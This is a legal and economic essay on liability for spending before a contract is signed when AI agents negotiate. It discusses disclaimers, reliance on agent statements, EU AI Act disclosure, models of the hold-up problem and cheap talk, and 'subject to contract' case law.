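A disclaimer is more persuasive when it specifically covers the statement that turned out to be false. In *Danann Realty v Harris* (1959), the buyer of a lease agreed in the contract that it wasn't relying on any statement about the building's expenses, then sued the seller for lying about them. New York's highest court dismissed the claim because of that clause, but said that a general statement that the contract contained the whole agreement would not have defeated a fraud claim.

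The same distinction applies to AI agents. If an agent displays the notice "This assistant can't confirm budgets. Ask our purchasing manager before you spend money," a toolmaker that starts work without asking has little excuse. But a general warning under each of the 2,000 messages from the earlier example doesn't help the 40 toolmakers identify the four that are wrong. If they took it literally, they would have to call the pump maker 2,000 times, which would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

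A notice can also be too hard to find. If it appears only in a menu the reader has to open, or only in terms on a website the toolmaker never visited, a court may decide that it never became part of the conversation.

### Warning signs in the deal

An absurd price is the clearest sign of a mistake. In 2003 a Singapore website, Digilandmall, accidentally offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them overnight and sued when the company refused to deliver. Singapore's courts held that the buyers had no contract because they had known the price was wrong. A buyer who had spent money expecting to receive those printers would struggle to show that this reliance was reasonable.

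Most mistaken prices are less obvious. BMW Toronto's chatbot offered about a third more for the car than the dealership later wanted to pay, and a customer could easily think the dealership was trying to keep him happy after an expensive breakdown. The toolmaker should ask why if the pump maker's agent offered twice his usual price, but an offer of 10 percent more for quick delivery would already include the reason.

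Contradictory messages also weaken a claim, as they did for the Frys in *Collision v. Nokia*. Suppose the agent writes at nine o'clock that the budget is approved and at two o'clock that it is "still waiting to hear from finance". The toolmaker should then stop and ask, but it shouldn't lose its claim for the steel it bought at ten, before it had any conflicting information. A court therefore needs to consider what the toolmaker knew when it incurred each expense.

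Experienced businesses have to be more alert. In *Centro Empresarial Cempresa v América Movil* (2011), the sellers of a stake in an Ecuadorian telecommunications company accused the majority owner of deceiving them about its value. New York's highest court rejected their claim. The sellers were sophisticated, already distrusted the owner and knew they lacked important financial information, yet they released the owner from legal claims without asking for the figures or a written guarantee.

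A toolmaker is in a similar position if it has seen two earlier budget approvals from the same agent come to nothing, or if it uses AI agents itself and has had to correct things they made up. But experience can also support reliance. If buyers in the trade usually confirm a budget by email and toolmakers usually start work based on that email, an experienced toolmaker has more reason to trust the message than a newcomer does. The pump maker can't easily object that its supplier followed the usual practice.

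### "Users can check for themselves"

Even without a warning sign, the pump maker could argue that everybody knows AI is unreliable, so the toolmaker should have checked. Google made a similar argument in Munich and lost.

In LG München I (2026), a judgment of May 28, Munich's regional court considered the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two related publishing companies had complained about the answers to searches that combined their online shop's name with the German word for "scam". The summary began with a yes, and its accusations included luring customers into subscriptions. It also linked the publishers to unrelated companies, though none of the pages Google cited made that link.

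Google argued that users could check the summary against the linked sources and knew not to trust information from AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but replied that a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that the summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. They noted that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to read every source anyway.

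This last point is strong, and it applies equally to negotiation. A company that uses an agent because suppliers can deal with it quickly shouldn't be able to argue that no sensible supplier would have believed the agent. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) objects more broadly to companies that honor their AI's statements only when it suits them.

The ruling is persuasive authority at most, though, because it didn't involve a negotiation or anyone who had relied on the AI. The publishers never believed the summary. It threatened their reputation because other people might believe it, and they couldn't prevent that by checking it themselves. The toolmaker could have protected its money with a phone call. The publishers also wanted an injunction, which doesn't require fault under German law, whereas the toolmaker wants damages. And the judges relied partly on the lack of any warning, so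 a deployer whose agent displays one could argue that its case is different.

Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the injunction is only interim. Google told Xpert.Digital that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). It also continued to argue that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

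The toolmaker has better support in older cases about people deciding whether to make a deal. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor exaggerated the income of his practice and gave the buyer papers that would have revealed the truth, but the buyer barely looked at them. England's Court of Appeal still let the buyer out of the contract, because someone who makes a false statement can't complain that the other side believed it. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), an English judge applied similar reasoning to negligence. He accepted in principle that a careless claimant's damages could be reduced, but refused to reduce them because the seller had intended the buyer to rely on its answer.

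American law distinguishes more sharply between fraud and negligence. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a victim of fraud generally has no duty to investigate, unless a quick look would have exposed the lie. In the Restatement's example, someone who buys a one-eyed horse after being told it is sound can't recover if he saw the horse before buying it. A victim of negligent misrepresentation can't recover if it was itself negligent in relying on the statement, although many states now reduce the damages instead. Version A is probably a negligence case, so the pump maker can more easily argue there that the toolmaker should have called.

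The outcome should depend on how easily the toolmaker could have called a person to check. A court might well reduce the toolmaker's damages if the toolmaker had been speaking to the purchasing manager all week and could have asked him about the budget in two minutes. But the toolmaker had nobody to call if the agent was the pump maker's only contact for suppliers.

### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

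Some people would trust a message less if they knew that software had written it. Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design those systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed" and observant person. Under the Act's timetable, it took effect on August 2, 2026. The postponements that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned other parts of the Act.

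The duty falls on the "provider", normally the developer. A pump maker can also be a provider if it builds its own agent, or has one built and puts it into service under its own name. The Act protects both consumers and people who deal with the agent at work, so an employee of the toolmaker should learn that the purchasing agent is software. But the Act doesn't require one agent to identify itself to another if no human takes part in the exchange.

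A provider that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't give the toolmaker damages. LG München I noted that the Act only lets people complain to a supervisory authority and leaves their existing legal remedies in place. Judges must therefore decide under ordinary law whether the disclosure made reliance less reasonable.

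The pump maker would argue that if the toolmaker knew it was dealing with software, it also knew that perhaps no manager had read the message and that language models sometimes invent facts. The toolmaker might then be expected to question a commitment that went well beyond what the agent was apparently there to do, as with Heyneman's sponsorship in Davos.

But the disclosure doesn't help much in judging whether a particular statement is reliable. An agent connected to the finance system may report a budget more accurately than a salesperson who half remembers a meeting. The pump maker knows whether the agent has that connection, but the toolmaker doesn't. It would also be strange if a company could obey a disclosure rule meant to protect people who deal with AI, and those people then lost their claims because the law treated them as warned against everything the AI said afterward.

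Disclosure should probably matter most for statements that would be surprising from a purchasing agent. If the agent has spent two weeks discussing dimensions, prices and dates, telling the toolmaker that the budget is approved appears to be part of its job, and the toolmaker can reasonably rely on it. If the same agent offers to buy the toolmaker's whole company, the toolmaker should wonder whether any human knows about the offer. The same offer from a human purchasing manager would raise similar, though perhaps smaller, doubts.

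When an agent passes for a human, a court should ask whether it would have been reasonable to believe a human purchasing manager, because the toolmaker can judge the message only by what it appears to be. Otherwise the pump maker could rely on a fact it had concealed to argue that the toolmaker should have been more careful. The concealment may also be a misrepresentation if the agent claimed to be a person and the toolmaker would have acted differently had it known the truth.

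### When both sides use agents

Suppose now that the toolmaker's own agent, instead of a human, receives the message "The budget is approved and we will sign on Friday. Please start." The agent orders €20,000 worth of steel and schedules the machines, and no human at the toolmaker sees the message until Friday. The pump maker might then argue that nobody relied on the message, because software doesn't believe anything.

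An English judge considered a simpler version of this problem in *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007). Renault offered discounts to members of an airline pilots' association, and a company used the scheme's code to order cars for nonmembers. Renault's computer system processed the orders. The judge held that someone can make a misrepresentation to a machine if the machine is set up to treat the transaction differently when given the correct information. Criminal law can be stricter. Germany's ordinary fraud offense requires deceiving a person, so in 1986 the country created a separate offense of computer fraud.

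Under the judge's test, a court only has to decide whether the false information changed the result, not what the software believed. That was easy to establish for Renault's system, which followed fixed rules. A language model may order the steel in some runs and not in others, so experts could run the toolmaker's agent many times with the false statement and many times with the true one, that the budget was still pending. If it orders the steel in 920 of 1,000 runs after reading "approved" and in 30 after reading "pending", the false statement almost certainly caused the purchase. If it orders the steel in 900 runs either way, the toolmaker's claim is weak, because its agent was badly configured and would probably have bought the steel anyway.

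What a company's staff know still matters. If the toolmaker's sales manager heard at a trade fair that the pump maker had frozen its spending, but let the agent carry on, the toolmaker can't justify its reliance by saying that its agent didn't know. This would follow the approach in *Quoine*, where the judges considered everything the programmer had known up to the time of the contract.

Cases where only the agent has the information are harder to decide. Suppose the pump maker sends a correction at noon, and the toolmaker's agent receives it but no human reads it. Under the American UETA, an electronic record counts as received even if no individual is aware of it. A toolmaker that chose to receive its customers' messages through software should therefore bear the risk that the software fails to act on one. The pump maker should bear the same risk when a supplier tells its agent that work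 has begun.

The toolmaker's reliance must also have been reasonable. To judge this, a court could treat the agent like an employee and ask whether a careful human would have ordered the steel after reading the same messages. Or it could treat the agent like a piece of equipment and ask whether the toolmaker's managers were careful when they let it order so much steel based on an unconfirmed message.

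A court should apply the same test to both sides, whichever test it prefers. German law already gives some support for this, because section 254 of the Civil Code, on careless claimants, refers to the rule on helpers in section 278. If German courts extend that rule to software, as Hacker proposes, the pump maker and the toolmaker would each answer for their own agent's carelessness.

Agents' usual behavior is a poor guide to what is reasonable. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the less-informed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 on a four-point credulity scale, where 2 means an agent examines claims critically and 3 means it tends to trust them without pushing back. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some businesses advertised themselves with fake awards and invented reviews. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet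 4.5, but GPT-4o and several small open models sent more money to the businesses that used them.

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third, even though comparing all three would have taken little effort. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. But if courts measured reasonable reliance by what agents usually do, a business could excuse almost any careless purchase by showing that other agents would have made it too.

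Asking an AI agent to confirm its own statement adds very little. If the toolmaker's agent asks whether the budget is really approved, the pump maker's agent will probably say yes, because its earlier message is still in the conversation. A useful check needs a different source, such as a manager or a record from the finance system, and many companies don't give their suppliers access to either. This limits how much more checking we can demand from software than from people, even though an agent can ask for confirmation in a second at any hour. But if the pump maker does provide a way to confirm budgets automatically and the toolmaker's agent doesn't use it, the toolmaker's reliance looks unreasonable, like that of the buyer of the one-eyed horse.

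If a statement is easy to check, that counts against the pump maker as well. It can compare its agent's message with its own budget before sending it, and that one check protects every supplier that receives the message. Otherwise, each supplier would have to check the message separately, with less information than the pump maker has. A court that expects the toolmaker's agent to verify a statement should therefore first ask why the pump maker's agent didn't verify it.

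Speed may be a better reason to expect more from software. Suppose the pump maker notices the false statement and corrects it after four minutes. A human toolmaker would barely have opened the message by then, but an agent could already have bought the steel and turned down the other job. The signing was planned for Friday, so the agent didn't need to act within four minutes. The toolmaker would have lost almost nothing by having its agent wait an hour, or ask a manager, before placing an order that can't be canceled.

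## Which liability rule leads people to spend the right amount before a deal?

An hour's delay costs the toolmaker little, but waiting until the pump maker has signed could be expensive. Katz explains in *When Should an Offer Stick?* (1996) that a supplier with advance notice can buy materials when they are cheap and work when business is slow, while a rushed job means overtime and waste. A buyer can use the same time to train staff or find customers. Early spending often makes a deal more valuable, but much of it is worthless if the deal falls through.

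Courts usually ask whether it was reasonable to spend the money. Katz objects that the answer can be circular, because early spending will become more common and look normal if courts protect the people who do it, and will look reckless if they don't. He prefers to ask which rule would lead the next toolmaker to spend the right amount.

### Too little or too much

Suppose a supplier can prepare for a deal in a way that makes it worth €50,000 more to the two sides together. The deal has a 60 percent chance of going ahead, and the preparation is worthless if it doesn't. The two sides agree on the price only after the supplier has prepared, and they split any gain equally.

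On average, the preparation adds 0.6 × 50 = 30, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 30. If it costs 20, the two sides together gain 10 on average.

If each side bears its own costs, however, the supplier won't prepare. It would pay the whole 20 but expect only half of the 30, or 15. By the time the parties discuss the price, the supplier has already spent its money, so the buyer can bargain as if that cost didn't exist. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

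Now suppose the buyer must reimburse all of the supplier's preparation whenever the talks fail. This raises the price even when the talks succeed, because the supplier can threaten to walk away and collect its costs. If the preparation costs 40, the buyer will accept a price 40 higher to avoid that bill. The supplier gets its 40 back either way, and keeps half of the extra 50 if the deal goes ahead. It expects to gain 15 however much the preparation costs, so it spends 40 on something worth 30 on average. The buyer loses 25 on average, and the two sides together lose 10.

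*Precontractual Reliance* (Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar, 2001) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a buyer and a seller can both prepare, each knows everything about the deal and about the other's spending, and neither minds risk. A court can verify what each side spent. Both sides spend too little with no liability and too much with full reimbursement. In the basic model the deal is always worth making, so the whole distortion comes from bargaining over the price. The example above adds a 40 percent chance of failure, but Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar report that their results generally hold with such a risk.

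Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar show that the hold-up problem remains even when both sides prepare and neither wants to walk away. If one side's preparation makes the other's less useful, the other side spends even less than it would if only it prepared.

Competition may help more. *Regulating Contract Formation* argues that a negotiator also prepares to get ahead of its rivals, and that in a fairly competitive market this is often enough to produce the right amount of preparation without liability. In the example, the supplier falls 5 short of breaking even on preparation that costs 20. If a prototype also improves its chance of winning the order, and that advantage is worth 6, the supplier will build the prototype at its own expense. But some of that 6 may come from a rival that loses the order, so competition can also lead suppliers to prepare too much.

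Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar find that liability can either discourage people from negotiating, as lawyers often worry, or encourage them to negotiate. With full reimbursement, the buyer in the example loses 5 on average even when the preparation costs a sensible 20, and it may refuse to negotiate if the rest of the deal is worth less than 5 to it. But some deals are worth making only if somebody prepares for them. With no liability, nobody prepares, so those negotiations never start.

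### Rules between the extremes

Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar then looked for rules that would avoid both problems. The two sides could share preparation costs in the same proportions as they share the gains, which means half each in the example. The buyer could instead reimburse the supplier only up to the amount that was worth spending. Or a court could make a party pay only if it bargained opportunistically, by insisting on a price that would leave the other side with an overall loss after its preparation costs.

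The table applies these rules to the example and shows each side's average gain or loss from the preparation. The supplier prepares if its own figure is positive, so a good rule makes that figure positive when preparation costs 20 and negative when it costs 40.

| Rule | Preparation costs 20 | Preparation costs 40 | What a court must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Supplier −5, buyer +15 | Supplier −25, buyer +15 | Nothing |
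| Full reimbursement | Supplier +15, buyer −5 | Supplier +15, buyer −25 | What the supplier spent |
| Equal sharing | Supplier +5, buyer +5 | Supplier −5, buyer −5 | Spending, and how the sides would have split the gains |
| Reimbursement up to the worthwhile amount | Supplier +15, buyer −5 | Supplier −25, buyer +15 | Spending, and how much was worth spending |
| Liability for opportunistic bargaining | Supplier +1, buyer +9 | Supplier −13, buyer +3 | Spending, and what the deal was worth to each side |

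To see how the last rule works, suppose the supplier has spent 20 on preparation and needs another 100 to finish a job worth 170 to the buyer. With no liability, they could agree on any price between 100 and 170. At 105, the supplier would lose 15 overall but still accept rather than lose the whole 20. Under the rule, a buyer that insists on less than 120 has to pay the supplier's 20 if the talks fail. The price range shrinks to between 120 and 170, and an even split of the gain leaves each side with 25.

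This rule only just works in the example, because the deal sometimes fails for a good reason. When that happens, nobody has bargained opportunistically, so the supplier bears the whole cost of preparing. The supplier would not prepare if it cost 22, even though preparing is worthwhile at any cost below 30.

All three rules require information that courts may not have. A judge would have to estimate how two companies would have divided the gains from a contract they never made, or how much each euro of preparation would have added to the contract's value. Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar accept that this limits the rules' practical use. They suggest splitting the costs evenly as a rule of thumb when neither side was clearly the stronger bargainer.

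They also propose a rule that is easier to apply. If a party states the terms on which it would make a deal, later insists on better ones, and the talks then fail, it must pay what the other side spent after the original statement. It doesn't have to sign the deal, and it may still try to renegotiate the price. The court mainly compares the original terms with the later demand, both of which are usually in writing. It must also decide whether circumstances had changed, because a party that withdraws when the deal no longer makes sense should owe nothing. A party could try to avoid the rule by keeping the agreed price but making an outrageous demand on some open point, such as the interest rate on installments. The court would have to treat such a demand as a retraction too.

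If the pump maker's agent had stated a price before writing "Please start", this rule would cover the toolmaker's €80,000. It would also cover the job the toolmaker turned down, since Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar count lost opportunities as preparation costs. In version B, the pump maker would have to show that something had made the tools a bad purchase. The model is less useful for version A because it assumes both sides know the facts, so nobody in it can make a false statement about a budget.

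In a 2004 essay, Ben-Shahar extended the idea so that the other side could sometimes hold the retracting party to its terms. Mann (2004), in *Contracts—Only With Consent*, replied with the example of a company that asks several suppliers for quotes on an industrial tool. If a request for a quote counted as a statement of terms, the company might owe money to every supplier it turned down. Ben-Shahar answers that such a request implies that only one supplier will win.

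Mann objects more convincingly that the theory applies only to "serious" proposals and assumes that people ignore all the others, when most of the existing law is about deciding which words are serious enough to rely on. He also doubts that people who change their terms are usually being opportunistic. A buyer negotiating for a company or an office building learns a great deal along the way and may lower the offer as a result.

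### Who can best judge the risk?

Katz would have the court identify the party that was best placed, when the money was spent, to judge whether the preparation was worthwhile, and make that party bear the loss. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider because it can avoid the waste most cheaply. Katz doesn't expect courts to make that judgment themselves. Preparation is worthwhile if its benefit multiplied by the chance of a deal exceeds its cost, but a court would have to estimate that chance as it was on the day someone spent the money, perhaps years earlier, and to value things like a job the supplier turned down.

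He illustrates the calculation with a building contractor that must spend $60,000 preparing for a job and depends on a subcontractor who may turn out to be unavailable. If the contractor starts in the first week, it can earn $20,000 but has a 20 percent chance of losing the $60,000. Starting in the fifth week carries no risk but earns only $4,000. The best time to start is the third week, when a 90 percent chance of earning $12,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $60,000 give an average profit of $4,800.

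Whether the contractor starts early depends on who will have the stronger bargaining position when the two sides settle the price. If the contractor is stronger, it expects to keep the profit, so it weighs the risk correctly and needs no legal protection. If the subcontractor is stronger, an unprotected contractor won't start early, because the subcontractor could take the benefit by raising its price. In that case, the law should hold the subcontractor to its offer. The subcontractor would make the offer in the third week, because it can expect to earn the most from it then.

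Katz uses this argument to compare two American cases. In *James Baird v Gimbel Brothers* (1933), a seller offered linoleum to contractors bidding for a public building, but had underestimated the quantity by about half. Its correction arrived after one contractor had submitted a bid based on the offer. The court let the seller withdraw. In *Drennan v Star Paving* (1958), California's highest court held a subcontractor to a similar mistaken bid.

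Later courts mostly followed *Drennan*, but Katz thinks *Baird* gives better incentives when many subcontractors compete. The contractor that wins the job can play them off against each other and keep most of the gain, so it should also bear the risk. But in franchising, the franchisor is usually the stronger side, so Katz would generally make it pay for preparations it encourages applicants to make, as Red Owl encouraged Hoffman to do.

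On this reasoning, the pump maker should probably bear the toolmaker's loss. Once the toolmaker has cut steel to the pump maker's drawings, nobody else wants the parts, while the pump maker can still buy from another supplier. The argument would be weaker if the pump maker needed the tools within a week and no other supplier could make them in time.

The right rule also depends on what each side knows. Katz notes that a subcontractor can recheck its own figures more easily than a contractor can recheck every bid it receives. A supplier knows more about its own costs and the other jobs it could take. Katz thinks both sides should have some reason to be careful, so he wouldn't reimburse clearly excessive spending even when the other side is the least-cost avoider.

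Craswell has more confidence in judges. According to Katz, Craswell's *Offer, Acceptance, and Efficient Reliance* (1996) argues that courts can often tell whether early spending was worthwhile, and that many rules about when an offer binds should depend on whether it was. The two could therefore disagree about a contractor that spent a sensible amount and was the stronger bargainer. Craswell would count the sensible spending in favor of protecting the contractor, while Katz would leave the cost with the contractor because it expected to keep the benefit.

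Katz's approach also requires information that courts may not have. Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar doubt that courts can measure bargaining power accurately, especially for a contract that was never made. Under Katz's approach, a court needs to know only which side had most of it, which is easier, but he lists six factors that affect it, including each side's patience, attitude to risk and reputation. He suspects his analysis will be more useful to companies designing their own arrangements than to courts.

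### When one side waits for the other to spend

Schwartz and Scott consider a more specific situation, in which two companies have a project that could take several forms but don't yet know which, if any, would be profitable. The companies agree on who will invest in what and when, but commit to going ahead only if a profitable version emerges. Both have to spend money to find out whether one does.

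This gives each side a reason to wait. Suppose the toolmaker agrees to spend €12,000 building a prototype while the pump maker spends €12,000 adapting a test bench. The toolmaker builds the prototype on time, but the pump maker quietly does nothing. If the prototype fails, the pump maker has saved its €12,000. If it works, the pump maker can push for a lower price because the toolmaker has already spent its money. Companies that expect such delays are less willing to make preliminary agreements. Schwartz and Scott would therefore require a party that strategically delays its agreed investment to reimburse the other side's verifiable spending.

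A court applying this rule doesn't have to calculate the ideal amount of preparation, because the parties have already agreed who should invest what. But it must distinguish a strategic delay from an innocent one. The rule also doesn't protect anyone who spends money before there is an agreement, as the toolmaker may have done. Kostritsky's *Uncertainty, Reliance, Preliminary Negotiations and the Hold Up Problem* disputes Schwartz and Scott's account of the case law, arguing from an extensive review that courts do award reliance losses in cases like Hoffman's even when the parties had reached no agreement.

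*Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements* criticizes scholars more broadly for focusing too much on protecting investments. Parties may have other reasons to accept legal duties while they negotiate, and courts have mainly looked for some loyalty to the terms already agreed.

### Cheap talk

Liability also affects what people say. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. It can still be informative when both sides benefit from the truth, as when two drivers tell each other which side of a narrow road they will take. A buyer who wants a supplier to start work has less reason to be honest than those drivers do.

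Suppose some buyers have an 80 percent chance of getting approval for a purchase, others have a 20 percent chance, and the supplier can't tell them apart. As before, the supplier's preparation costs 20 and adds 50, but this time the two sides have agreed in advance to split that 50 equally. With no liability, if the supplier prepares, the likely buyer gains 20 on average and the unlikely buyer gains 5. Both therefore write "We are almost certain to sign," so the message doesn't help the supplier tell which kind of buyer sent it.

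Now suppose a buyer who writes this must pay the 20 if it doesn't sign. On average, the likely buyer still gains 16, but the unlikely buyer loses 11. Only the likely buyer therefore sends the message, so the supplier can believe it.

This works only if courts understand the message correctly. A buyer who is unlikely to go ahead might honestly write, "We are interested, but approval is a long way off." If a court is seriously likely to treat that as a promise, the buyer may say nothing, and the two sides may never discover a deal that would have suited them both. Johnston applied the theory of cheap talk to contract law in *Communication and Courtship* (1999) and warned that liability for statements made before a deal could shrink the market and make bargainers too cautious. According to Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar, his analysis concentrates on liability that arises because judges misunderstand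 a statement. His warning therefore applies more to liability for vague words than to liability for a plain statement that a budget has been approved.

### What changes when software negotiates?

None of these models was designed for AI agents, so the conclusions that follow are inferences from the models, not their authors' findings.

The first change is that contacting another supplier costs almost nothing. If a purchasing manager spends €200 worth of time on each new supplier, a 1 percent chance of saving €5,000 doesn't justify contacting one, because that chance is worth only €50 on average. An agent can contact a supplier for a few cents, so many more messages will come from buyers who are unlikely to buy. If the chance of a deal falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, the preparation in the example is worth 5 instead of 30, and a supplier shouldn't spend 20 on it.

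The case for liability based on ordinary encouragement is weaker when few buyers are serious, because liability would lead suppliers to prepare for deals that will probably never happen and would penalize a cheap and useful way of searching for partners. But suppliers also need a way to recognize the serious buyers. The case for liability is therefore stronger for a specific factual claim or a request to start work, because a buyer who may owe damages for those words has a reason to use them carefully.

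Parallel negotiations also support the usual rule that losing bidders bear their own costs. If 40 toolmakers have an equal chance of winning one order, preparation that adds 50 to the deal is worth only 1.25 to each of them. With full reimbursement, all 40 could still prepare, spending 800 in total to make a single deal worth 50 more. Katz notes that it can make sense for several suppliers to prepare at once, but that each should wait longer as the number of rivals grows.

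The answer changes if the agent tells all 40 suppliers to start, as in the earlier example. If the pump maker had to reimburse the 39 losers, it would owe 780, so it would choose a supplier first and ask only that one to prepare. Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar's exception for requests sent to several suppliers makes sense when the suppliers know they are competing, but it shouldn't protect a buyer whose agent lets each supplier believe it has already won.

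Repeated errors affect who is the least-cost avoider. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 messages in the earlier example announce a decision, such as an approved budget, and that four of those announcements are false. If each false announcement leads a toolmaker to spend €80,000, the total waste is €320,000. The pump maker could prevent all four errors by connecting its agent to the finance system for €6,000. The toolmakers could instead check all 300 announcements by phone at €30 a call, for a total of €9,000.

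The pump maker can avoid the loss at a lower cost than the toolmaker here, but only because its agent makes so many announcements. The two costs are equal at 200 announcements, and for a single announcement the toolmaker's call costs far less. The argument for making deployers liable is therefore strong for a company whose agent negotiates all day, but weak for someone who uses an agent once to sell a car.

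Without liability, each toolmaker would face an average loss of about €1,070 per announcement, so a sensible one would make the €30 call. Together, the toolmakers would spend €9,000 on something the pump maker could have done for €6,000, so the better rule would save €3,000, not €320,000. The saving is much larger if the toolmakers have nobody to call, because they must then either accept the risk or stop preparing for deals that would have benefited both sides.

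Once an automatic budget check existed, the toolmaker could avoid the loss at lower cost than the pump maker. At one cent each, checking all 300 announcements would cost €3. The pump maker should still pay if the checking service gives a false answer. Only the pump maker can build this service, and it already has some reason to do so, since it shares the gains when suppliers prepare at the right time. Making it liable for unchecked statements until the service exists would give it another reason.

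An agent's records can also help a judge estimate how likely the deal was, for example by showing how many rival negotiations were under way, but not how much the toolmaker's preparation would have added to the deal. The records help most with the rule on retracted terms, because that rule depends largely on what each side proposed and what the other spent afterward.

However, agents also strengthen Mann's objection to that rule. A human buyer might propose two or three prices in a week, whereas an agent might try 40 combinations of price, quantity and delivery date in an hour. If every combination counted as a statement of terms, deployers would either stop their agents from exploring possible deals or attach a disclaimer to everything the agents write. A court could avoid this by applying the rule only when the agent had also asked the other side to start work or knew that the other side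 was about to start.

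## How can an AI agent show whether it is committed?

A supplier that receives 40 combinations of price and quantity from a buyer's agent in an hour needs to know which, if any, the buyer would honor. A commitment signal is a statement, record or payment that shows the counterparty how firmly the agent's deployer is bound. Signals that cost the sender money if the deal fails are more convincing than statements that carry no penalty.

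### From friendly messages to a signed contract

The table lists the usual signals, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Signal | What the counterparty learns | What it costs the sender | Usual legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory talk | The sender is interested for now | Almost nothing | No contract, but a false statement of fact can still lead to liability |
| "Subject to contract" | Neither side has committed itself, even if they agree on every term | The sender can't hold the other side to the deal either | In England, no contract unless both sides later drop the condition |
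| Non-binding letter of intent | The main terms, and that someone took the time to write them down | Management time | No duty to sign, though individual clauses may bind |
| Firm offer with an expiry time | The exact terms it can accept, and the deadline | The chance to deal with someone else before the deadline | Acceptance in time makes a contract, but some legal systems let the sender withdraw first |
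| Agreement to reimburse early costs | How much it can safely spend | The agreed costs if the deal fails | A small contract of its own |
| Deposit or break-up fee | The sender loses money by withdrawing | The deposit or fee | Depends heavily on the wording |
| Signed contract | The sender has committed itself | The price, or damages for refusing to pay it | Damages can include the lost profit |

The order of these signals depends on the country. A promise to keep an offer open is a stronger signal than a reimbursement agreement in Germany, but a weaker one in England. Suppose the pump maker's agent offers to buy the tools at a stated price and promises to keep the offer open until noon on Friday. Under German law, the pump maker is normally bound by that promise, as it is under the UN convention that governs many international sales of goods. In the United States, a merchant's signed offer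 to buy or sell goods can be irrevocable for up to three months. Under English law, the pump maker can withdraw the offer before the toolmaker accepts, unless the toolmaker has given something in return for the promise.

A negotiator can easily show that it is not yet committed by writing "subject to contract", and a party that ignores those words can lose a lot of money. In *Regalian v London Docklands* (1995), a property developer spent almost £3 million preparing to build on land that it was negotiating for on those terms. When the deal failed, an English judge refused to make the landowner pay any of that money, because both sides had known that either could withdraw.

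Leaving out the words "subject to contract" can also count against a party that later denies it made a deal, even if the talks took place in a chat. The streaming company DAZN negotiated South Korean broadcasting rights for football's Club World Cup with Coupang, a rival service, largely over WhatsApp. In *DAZN Limited v Coupang Corp*, the English Court of Appeal held that two short rounds of email in early 2025 completed a binding contract. Forsters' *Instant messages, long term consequences* notes that the two companies had not made their talks "subject to contract", which wasn't decisive but counted against DAZN. An AI agent that negotiates by chat runs the same risk in each negotiation.

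An agreement to reimburse early costs filters out buyers who don't expect to sign. A promise to reimburse the toolmaker up to €20,000 if the deal falls through costs the pump maker at most €2,000 on average if the pump maker is 90 percent likely to sign, but up to €16,000 if it is 20 percent likely to.

A deposit paid before signature shows commitment only if the parties agree that the seller may keep it after the buyer withdraws. In *Chillingworth v Esche* (1924), buyers of land paid a deposit under an agreement that was still subject to a proper contract, then withdrew, and the English Court of Appeal let them recover it. The seller should also wait for the money to arrive before treating the deposit as a sign of commitment. According to Casemine's *No Deemed Fulfilment in English Law*, the UK Supreme Court held in 2025 that a ship buyer's deposit becomes payable only when the express conditions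 for it are satisfied.

### When work begins before the signature

Conduct can override the words "subject to contract". The leading English decision is the UK Supreme Court's *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller GmbH & Company KG* (2010). Müller, a dairy company, wanted RTS to build automated equipment for repacking pots at its English plant. In February 2005 Müller sent RTS a letter of intent with the full price, £1,682,000, and told it to start immediately. The two sides were to agree and sign a detailed contract within four weeks.

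Both sides accepted that the document, though called a letter of intent, had created a binding interim contract. Müller alone could end the project early, but would then have to reimburse RTS's reasonable out-of-pocket expenses, without any profit. At RTS's request, Müller agreed to include engineering time and the cost of canceling subcontracts.

The interim contract expired in May. By July 5 the parties had settled essentially all the terms of the detailed contract, but under clause 48 the draft would have no effect until each side had signed a copy and exchanged it, and neither ever did. RTS kept working and Müller kept paying installments of the price. On August 25 they agreed to change the plan so that RTS would supply one production line before the other. Nobody asked whether they had a contract until they fell out in November.

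The trial judge found a contract that left out the detailed conditions, and the Court of Appeal found no contract. The Supreme Court held that by August 25 the parties had a contract on all the agreed terms, because their conduct showed that they had dropped the requirement of signatures. It stressed that a court will not lightly reach that conclusion. The parties' agreement to drop the requirement must be unequivocal, but a court can infer it from their messages and from conduct that each side knows about. Four facts together persuaded the judges: the parties had agreed on the price, they had settled every term they considered essential, RTS had done a great deal of work, and they had changed the plan without making the change "subject to contract".

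Few of these facts support the toolmaker. It worked for only a few days, the pump maker paid nothing, and the parties may not yet have agreed on important terms. The agent's announcement that the parties would sign on Friday also suggests that signing still mattered. The judges advised parties to "agree first and to start work later".

The decision poses a greater risk to a deployer. RTS and Müller took six months to abandon their condition that the contract be signed. Software that can accept changes, schedule deliveries and pay invoices could do the same in an afternoon, without any manager noticing that the company was performing a contract it had never signed. To prevent this, the deployer can store the stage of the negotiation as a setting that the language model can't change. While the setting is "unsigned", the system adds "subject to contract" to every agreed change and refuses to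 pay an installment or accept a delivery until a human approves.

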